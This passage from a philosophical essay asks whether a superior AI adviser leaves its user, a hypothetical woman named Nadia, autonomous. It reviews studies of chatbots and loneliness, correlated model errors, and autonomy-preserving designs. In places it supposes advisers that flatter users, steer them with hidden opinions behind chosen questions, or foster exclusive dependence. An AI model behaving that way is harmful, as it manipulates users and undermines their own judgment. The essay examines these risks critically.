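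A new relationship with an AI adviser could weaken a controlling family's hold on someone, but in D nothing could weaken the adviser's own hold on Nadia. Her commitments of the last eight years grew out of one conversation, and she has nowhere else to take her doubts about them.

Westlund is fairly hopeful about people whose values nobody has questioned, because she thinks most cultures are complex and interconnected enough to offer "some footholds for critical challenge". Even a strict village may have a rebellious aunt, or neighbors who do things differently. Nobody chose the aunt for her effect on the villagers' beliefs. A superior adviser knows far more objections than the aunt does and might tell Nadia a hundred of them, but Nadia would hear only the ones it thought worth raising. If it wrongly dismissed an objection, it would leave that one out without meaning to mislead her.

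A friend also has evidence that the adviser lacks, because the adviser knows mainly what Nadia tells it. A friend who spent a day in the valley might see her brighten when a school party arrived and go quiet when the surveyor did, reactions she had never mentioned because she hadn't noticed them.

### Part of autonomy or protection for it?

Some constitutive views count an adequate range of options as part of autonomy. One could extend this to confidants and say that an aim is autonomous only if the person had several people to talk it over with. Nadia would then lack autonomy in D by definition.

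Westlund's case of a person who is answerable but unchallenged counts against this, because for Westlund autonomy depends on how a person would respond to a challenge, not on whether anyone has made one. Suppose that Nadia's three closest friends moved abroad last month and stopped writing. She has the same aim as before and would meet the same objections in the same way, so it would be odd if the valley had stopped being her own aim because they left.

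Requiring plurality would also count against many people who seem to govern themselves. On content-neutral accounts, a preference for relative isolation can be as autonomous as one for family life. A hermit may speak to nobody for years. A long-married couple may confide only in each other, and nuns have plenty of company but have all taken the same vows. Denying that any of them could be autonomous would confuse autonomy with sociability.

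But these examples are less reassuring about D than they seem. A hermit has usually lived among people who had other plans for him, so he has kept his aim despite some opposition. A husband who is his wife's only confidant is wrong often enough for her to notice, and the two influence each other equally. Apart from the adviser that suggested Nadia's aim, perhaps no one she trusted has ever objected to it. If she formed her aim about the valley while she still had close friends, and they drifted away later, she is more like the hermit. If the adviser was already her only confidant, she has more reason to wonder how she came to have that aim.

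So plurality seems to protect autonomy without being part of it. Access to other people, however, may be part of autonomy. The hermit can walk back to town, but Nadia might have lost the ability to make friends, or everyone in the village might now confide in an adviser of their own. She would then lack an option that matters a great deal to how she lives, which would reduce her global autonomy on Oshana's account.

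Having other advisers is still a useful protection. Relying on the AI alone doesn't mean there is anything wrong with a person's aims, but if there is, the person will find out later than they would with other advisers.

### Does AI use crowd out human company?

Variant D would be a rare misfortune if AI advisers did not affect people's friendships. Studies of current chatbots give mixed evidence on whether they affect friendships, and the main randomized trials have lasted only a few weeks.

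In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to type or speak, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely but also saw slightly less of others. Everyone used AI, so something else, such as the season, could have caused either change. People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier and saw less of others, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and sociable they were at the start. But participants largely chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month may both avoid her friends and use a chatbot more.

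The same trial gives firmer evidence about whom people want to talk to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports how many participants would choose an AI to discuss personal issues and how many would choose a human. Participants could choose both.

| Topics discussed for 28 days | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
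| Whatever they liked | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Because the topics were assigned at random, the personal conversations probably caused much of the shift. Most people still wanted to talk to humans, and a preference on a questionnaire may not change whom they call. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues had people discuss an emotional experience for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. However, the human was a stranger, whereas Nadia would be giving up friends.

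In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested displacement more directly by paying 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants. About half stopped for two weeks and the rest for one day, while a browser extension blocked the main AI websites. Most participants had used AI mainly for practical tasks. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the number of people they met in person rose by 0.18 standard deviations more. Some had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas that they would otherwise have got from AI.

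Two weeks after the ban ended, the two-week group was still less lonely. They also reported a greater sense of autonomy, though the questionnaire measured how autonomous they felt, not whether their aims were their own. These effects are small, and 42% of the two-week group's comments described little or no change in their social lives. Participants also knew how long they were giving up AI, so some may have sought company because they expected to need it. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group.

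A longer study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service offering chatbots with invented personalities, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the follow-up, users who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with other people in person, and this was associated with lower well-being. The study can't show whether the involvement or the reduced time with people came first, because it measured both in the same follow-up survey.

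Other trials found no such displacement. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, gave 2,028 British adults chatbots that ranged from cold to very friendly. After four weeks, people with friendlier chatbots were more attached to them, but no more or less lonely or socially connected than people with colder ones. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of daily chats with three weeks of word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or relationships, and after one and two weeks its users wanted more contact with others.

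Nadia could end up in D without quarrelling with anyone. Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal problem with a flattering or a neutral AI, then imagine discussing the problem with someone close to them. Those who had talked to the flattering AI were more inclined to feel they had already talked about the problem enough, and expected it to take more effort to make the other person understand. The differences were modest after one conversation, but if Nadia felt that way most evenings for eight years, she might stop ringing people.

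### Would five AI advisers do?

Nadia could instead consult five superior advisers from five companies. How much she would gain depends on whether they make the same mistakes.

Suppose each adviser estimates how many salmon the river will hold in ten years, and all five are equally accurate. Averaging their estimates helps because one adviser's error partly cancels another's. If their errors are independent, the average of *n* estimates has a variance (a measure of how widely it misses) that is 1/*n* of a single adviser's. Now let *r* be the correlation between any two advisers' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of the average is then (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of a single adviser's. So *n* correlated advisers are worth only this many independent ones:

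*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For five advisers with a correlation of 0.8, this comes to 5 ÷ 4.2, or about 1.2.

| Correlation between errors | 5 advisers count as | 100 advisers count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.8, any number of them together are worth at most 1.25 independent advisers. Nadia could do equally well with one adviser and a friend whose errors are typically twice as large, if his errors are independent of the adviser's and she gives his estimate a fifth of the total weight. A much weaker judge seldom changes the answer to a yes-or-no question, but his estimate of a number can improve hers a little each time. This benefit shrinks if the friend asks an AI before he answers.

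Measurements of existing models suggest that their errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This figure is not a value of *r*, so it can't go straight into the formula. But the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, which is a reason to doubt that five superior advisers would catch one another's rare mistakes.

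Choosing an aim is more like answering an open-ended request than taking a test, and different models can give similar answers to open-ended requests too. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, and most of the answers described time as either a river or a weaver. Five advisers might likewise all suggest the valley without any of them suggesting teaching music. Models' manner has also been changing in the same direction. Kirk and colleagues rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that their tendency to befriend the user rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale.

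Several advisers could still protect Nadia from any one company. If one adviser began to praise land its company wanted to sell, the other four would probably not join in, even if their judgment was otherwise very similar. Five AIs in D would therefore be largely independent in who controls them, but perhaps not in how they think.

### When an AI is the first to listen

A woman who looks after her sick father on a remote farm may have no one to confide in. Her family has never asked what she wants, and then an AI does. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) studied Reddit discussions among people who turn to chatbots for support, and found that they value a listener who is always available, doesn't judge them and can't feel burdened. People who post on Reddit may not be typical, but the woman on the farm could easily value an AI for the same reasons.

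Her case fits better with the view that having several advisers protects autonomy than with the view that it is part of autonomy. If it were part of autonomy, she would still fail the test, however much better she now understood what she wanted. But she may have gained a great deal from the AI, her first adviser, even though relying on it alone leaves her badly placed if it misleads her.

It is less clear how much an AI relieves loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who used a chatbot daily for a week felt less lonely after each session, but the control group also became less lonely over the week, perhaps because the daily check-ins felt caring. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) found that loneliness fell slightly faster over a semester among students with an AI well-being program than among those without one. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot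 at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students, who each day either texted a student they didn't know, talked to a supportive chatbot or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, thinks AI companions might still help people with fewer chances to meet others, such as the elderly.

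The chatbot in that trial expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a human. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that people need the chance to give support as well as receive it. This may matter for autonomy too, because people learn a good deal about what they want by watching their friends achieve their own aims. In D nobody confides in Nadia, so she never has to say what she thinks of a friend's plan to leave his job, and never sees how it turns out for him.

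The woman on the farm could use her AI to reach other people. Some of the people Huang and colleagues studied rehearse difficult conversations with a chatbot before having them. She might practise telling her brother that she can't look after their father alone, and then ring him.

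## Can an adviser be designed so that its user stays autonomous?

The chatbot helps the woman on the farm practise a hard conversation, but it could have told her what to decide and written the message to her brother. Its behaviour depends largely on how its developers trained it. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed designs that leave more decisions to the user, and two large developers have included related aims in their public guidance.

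### Two replies to one question

Suppose that eight years ago, before anyone had mentioned the valley, Nadia asked her adviser, "What should I do with my life?" It could have answered in either of these ways.

| A verdict | An inquiry |
|---|---|
| "Restore the river valley. You're happiest outdoors, you like work whose results you can see, and people like you usually stick with projects of this kind. Start by ringing the farmer who owns the lowest field." | "I have a leaning, and I'll tell you what it is whenever you like. You've talked most warmly about the river, about teaching your nephew the piano, and about the winter you ran the food bank. If each went only moderately well, which would you still be glad to have spent ten years on? And is there anything you've wanted that you haven't told me about?" |

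The verdict may be excellent advice, but the inquiry gives Nadia several options and a question she has to answer herself: what would she be glad to have done even without much success?

There is some evidence that an adviser should offer options rather than verdicts. According to research that Jovchevski and colleagues review, people over-rely on automated systems more when the systems recommend a specific action than when they only support a person's own analysis. Adding reasons to a verdict may not solve this, because in some of the studies they cite, explanations did not reliably stop people from accepting wrong suggestions and sometimes made them accept more. Much of this research concerned work such as flying and medical diagnosis, where a suggestion can be plainly wrong.

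### An adviser that inquires

Koralus (2025) makes the most developed proposal of this kind in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*. He thinks people face a dilemma. They may need AI to cope with the growing number of choices in modern life, but using it may lead them to live by priorities that did not originate with them. He is especially worried about nudges, which change what people do without removing any of their options. For example, an employer nudges its staff when it enrols them in a pension plan unless they opt out. An AI could tailor nudges to each person for nearly every choice they make.

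Koralus's alternative is an AI that behaves like a good philosophy tutor. It would ask questions, because a question can lead someone to change her mind by her own judgment, whoever asks it. Suppose a student thinks that knowledge is justified true belief. Her tutor asks about a man who looks at his watch at noon and believes it is noon, not realizing that the watch has stopped at twelve. His belief is true and he has a good reason for it, but most people conclude that he doesn't know the time. If the student gives up her theory as a result, she has judged the case for herself, even though the tutor raised it.

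Koralus describes the tutor's goal as *erotetic equilibrium*, from the Greek word for questioning. A person's judgment is in equilibrium if she would still hold it after considering any of an appropriate range of questions, even if she has not considered them all. A hungry man in a hurry might use an app to order fish and vegetables from the nearest good restaurant, and he would probably choose the same after an hour's thought. If the app shows him a large sign about today's most popular dish, he may order that instead for fear of missing out, a reason he would not stand by. The sign makes his choice less autonomous even though it removes none of his options.

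Some questions fall outside the appropriate range. Someone enjoying dinner with friends doesn't have to consider whether they could find better company elsewhere. Likewise, an adviser that asked Nadia every week whether some other life might suit her better would unsettle a judgment she had no need to defend.

Deciding which questions are appropriate is the difficult part. Koralus relies on communities of inquirers, who tend to agree on which questions matter even when they disagree about the answers. Philosophers are one such community. Nadia's includes farmers, volunteers and her sister, and she would not hear their questions if she listened only to the adviser.

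### Warnings, pauses and separate jobs

Buijsman and colleagues propose several smaller changes that could be made to any kind of adviser. One is to add *defeaters*, warnings that give the user a reason to doubt a particular answer. Some defeaters concern the system's reliability. Nadia's adviser might tell her that it has data on few people who gave up paid work as young as she did, so its prediction about her is less reliable than usual. Others point out a fact the system has ignored. NarxCare, software that estimates whether a patient may be addicted to opioids, can include painkillers bought for a pet in the patient's risk score. A note that a vet had prescribed them would give the doctor a reason to discount the score.

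Another proposal is "positive friction", a deliberate pause that gets people to reflect. Buijsman and colleagues want it mainly to make people aware that their values are shifting, since people can't endorse or reject a change they haven't noticed. The adviser could tell Nadia that she put her friends before the valley three years ago but has lately done the opposite, and ask whether she stands by the change. *Reflection Machines*, which Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, do something similar for single recommendations. They ask a doctor why the system might have suggested a diagnosis, what else could explain the symptoms, and what it may have overlooked.

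Buijsman and colleagues also recommend giving people a job of their own instead of having them check the AI's work. In a Swedish breast-screening study they describe, one radiologist and an AI replaced the usual two radiologists. Each read the scans independently, and either could refer a patient for more tests. Screening became more efficient and more sensitive, and the radiologist went on reading scans unaided. In another study, by contrast, the quality of consultants' problem-solving fell by 23% when a language model wrote the first draft of their reports. Nadia could copy the radiologists by writing down her own answer before she hears the adviser's.

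These proposals mostly concern single answers. Arianna Manzini and colleagues consider when a person's whole relationship with an AI assistant is appropriate, judging it by four values taken from good human relationships: benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care. They warn against assistants that harm users directly, limit their personal development, exploit their emotional dependence, or let them become materially dependent without a proper commitment to their needs. Even if an adviser asked Nadia perfect questions, this last problem would arise if the company let her build eight years of work around it and then shut it down with a week's notice.

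### What the tests measured

Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, built a system meant to support people without making them dependent. For each message, it drafts five replies, one of which becomes more cautious the more vulnerable the user seems. Four automatic raters score every draft from 1 to 5, and the system sends the one with the highest total:

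autonomy support − dependency risk − 1.25 × coercion risk + 0.35 × supportiveness

The average total score on 200 invented conversations was 0.41, compared with 0.16 for an ordinary fine-tuned model.

| | Ordinary model | New system | Contribution to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy support | 3.79 | 3.81 | 0.02 |
| Dependency risk | 2.33 | 2.30 | 0.03 |
| Coercion risk | 2.05 | 1.89 | 0.20 |
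| Supportiveness | 3.62 | 3.62 | 0.00 |

About four-fifths of the gain came from less coercive wording, and autonomy support hardly changed. The same automatic raters both chose and graded the replies, so the system may partly have learned to produce replies that these raters score highly. One human rater compared 24 pairs of replies and preferred the new system's in 14. Chance alone would produce a result at least that favorable about 27% of the time. Manir and Oates call this a pilot and treat it as only suggestive.

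Their experiment also measured only the text of replies that no real user received, so it can't show whether anyone became better at making decisions. The Swedish study counted cancers, and the study of consultants judged their reports. Buijsman and colleagues say their proposals for defeaters and friction still need empirical support.

A more informative test would resemble the experiment in which students' comments on one another's work got worse once the AI prompts stopped. Researchers could give some people an adviser that gives verdicts and others one that asks questions. A year later, they could ask both groups to make a real choice without an adviser, and check whether people thought of options for themselves and changed their minds when they learned something relevant.

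### What developers have promised

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organizes the document around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

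In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage that bears most directly on Nadia. The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, to consequences she has overlooked, or to a chance to think more carefully. For example, it may point out that she could regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. This is a good rule for a superior adviser, which could often predict her choice correctly and might then act on its prediction without letting her choose. Mowshowitz complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases.

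In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI also says it intends to optimize replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Whether this limits dependence turns largely on who decides what is beneficial, since Nadia enjoys her daily talks and might judge them beneficial. The company also admits that its models do not yet fully behave as the Model Spec describes.

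*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its models, accepts a user's reliance on Claude if she would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who wants working code may not want to learn programming. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while helping her find support elsewhere. That would matter a great deal to the version of Nadia whose only confidant is her adviser. Anthropic warns that Claude's behavior might not always match these ideals.

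A test of whether a person would endorse her reliance after reflection is procedural, much like Friedman's and Christman's. It lets people decide which skills they care about, but the Deferential Wife's reliance on her husband might also pass. The test depends on what a person would endorse, which the AI has to guess. The guess is safest when she can correct it, so an adviser should sometimes ask her whether she is content with how much she leaves to it.

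### Is it paternalistic to hold back an answer?

A woman who has been up all night with her sick father and asks whether to call a doctor does not want to hear "What do you feel would be best?" Even when nothing is urgent, an adult who asks for an opinion and gets a question may reasonably feel managed. An adviser that knows the answer but withholds it to help her grow is overruling her for her own good.

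The objection holds for facts and predictions. If the adviser expects Nadia to hate teaching within two years, it should tell her. The objection is weaker when several aims would be equally good and only her commitment could settle which is hers. In that case, the adviser has no correct answer to withhold, and it can tell her so.

The adviser may still have a recommendation, but it could ask for the user's own view first and then give its opinion if she still wants it. Refusing when she asks again would override her decision about how to decide. She could also ask it in advance to hold back, as the man with the alcohol cabinet asked his friend to keep the key, and then by refusing it would be following her own instructions.

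Most people never change their settings, however. Koralus notes that employees may stay in a default pension plan because they never look at the paperwork. He offers inquiry as an alternative to nudging, but if developers make it the default because they think it is good for people, most users will probably experience it as a nudge towards reflection. This seems a mild form of paternalism, provided the developers are open about it and users can get a direct answer just by asking for one.

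### Questions can steer too

The adviser chose the three activities mentioned in its question to Nadia, so the question is less neutral than it looks. The adviser also asked her to imagine that each went only moderately well, which favors things she enjoys doing over ambitions that are worthwhile only if they succeed. A different question, such as what she would most regret never having tried, might have led her to the piano.

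Koralus accepts that questions can manipulate, and that a tutor's own opinions influence which questions he asks. He answers that the tutor must really be seeking the truth and trying to help the student reach a stable view of her own. The student can then take on every question the tutor thinks important and still disagree with him. This describes an honest tutor well, but a student can't easily check that she has one. Koralus observes that a beginner often can't tell what her tutor thinks, and he considers this compatible with good teaching. For someone choosing how to live, a hidden opinion that influences the questions may be worse than an open one, because she can't allow for it.

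In reply to a related worry about Reflection Machines, Jovchevski and colleagues argue that people are less likely to defer to a system that only asks questions, because it doesn't present anything as fact. That may be true, but someone can steer Nadia without her deferring to them. She also can't check a question for accuracy as she can a forecast. In the experiment on opinions about feminism, people moved towards whichever position the AI held. An AI that held a position and only asked questions might have a similar effect, and researchers could test this with much the same method.

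Until they do, some simple precautions seem sensible. Nadia could write down her answer before the conversation to see how far it moves. The adviser could wait to state its leaning until she has given hers. Her sister could ask her the same question over lunch, without knowing which activities the adviser picked. If Nadia gives her sister a different answer, she will learn that her choice depends on who is asking, and she can think about why.

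### What friction costs

Pausing to reflect takes time and sometimes leads people to replace a good answer with a worse one. Suppose Nadia is right 70% of the time and her adviser, whose answers she normally follows, is right 95% of the time. A prompt that made her decide a random tenth of questions herself would lower her accuracy from 95% to 92.5%.

Well-aimed warnings could instead make her more accurate. Suppose the adviser is right 95% of the time overall and flags the tenth of questions on which it is least reliable. If it is right on only 60% of those, it must be right on nearly 99% of the rest. If Nadia decides the flagged questions herself and is still right 70% of the time, she will be right 96% of the time overall. This is a reason to give users defeaters rather than general encouragement to think harder. The gain depends on the adviser identifying its least reliable answers correctly,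 and on Nadia still being able to judge those questions, which may be harder than average for her too.

Friction also loses its effect over time. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that compulsory reflection can become a formality, and that it doesn't suit decisions people must make in seconds. A user who had to pause before every answer for eight years would probably start clicking through without reflecting. But choosing a life's work is seldom urgent, and people do it only a few times. Delaying that choice by a month would do Nadia little harm, so developers could save most of the friction for choices of that size.

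### Who decides how much room she gets?

An adviser may still resemble the kindly master if it could steer Nadia at will and asks open questions only because it or its company prefers to. Published commitments help somewhat, because users and journalists can compare a model's behavior with what the company promised. But the company can rewrite its commitments. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's October revision cut back sections that had told its models to love humanity and be curious. Users could read about the change but had no power to stop it.

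Koralus seems to see this problem, since his list of design features includes much more than good questions. He wants users to own the important parts of their systems, with protection against unauthorized changes and against pressure from companies or governments. He also wants enough privacy to protect freedom of thought, since people who suspect someone is listening may censor themselves even while deliberating. And he wants a market where users can choose between advisers and between the sets of questions those advisers use.

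These features would give Nadia control over how much the adviser leaves her to decide, but less control over how it uses the influence it still has. She could tell it to offer three options without recommending one until she asks, and the company could be unable to change that instruction. But the adviser would still choose the three options, so she would also need a way to find out which ones it had left out.
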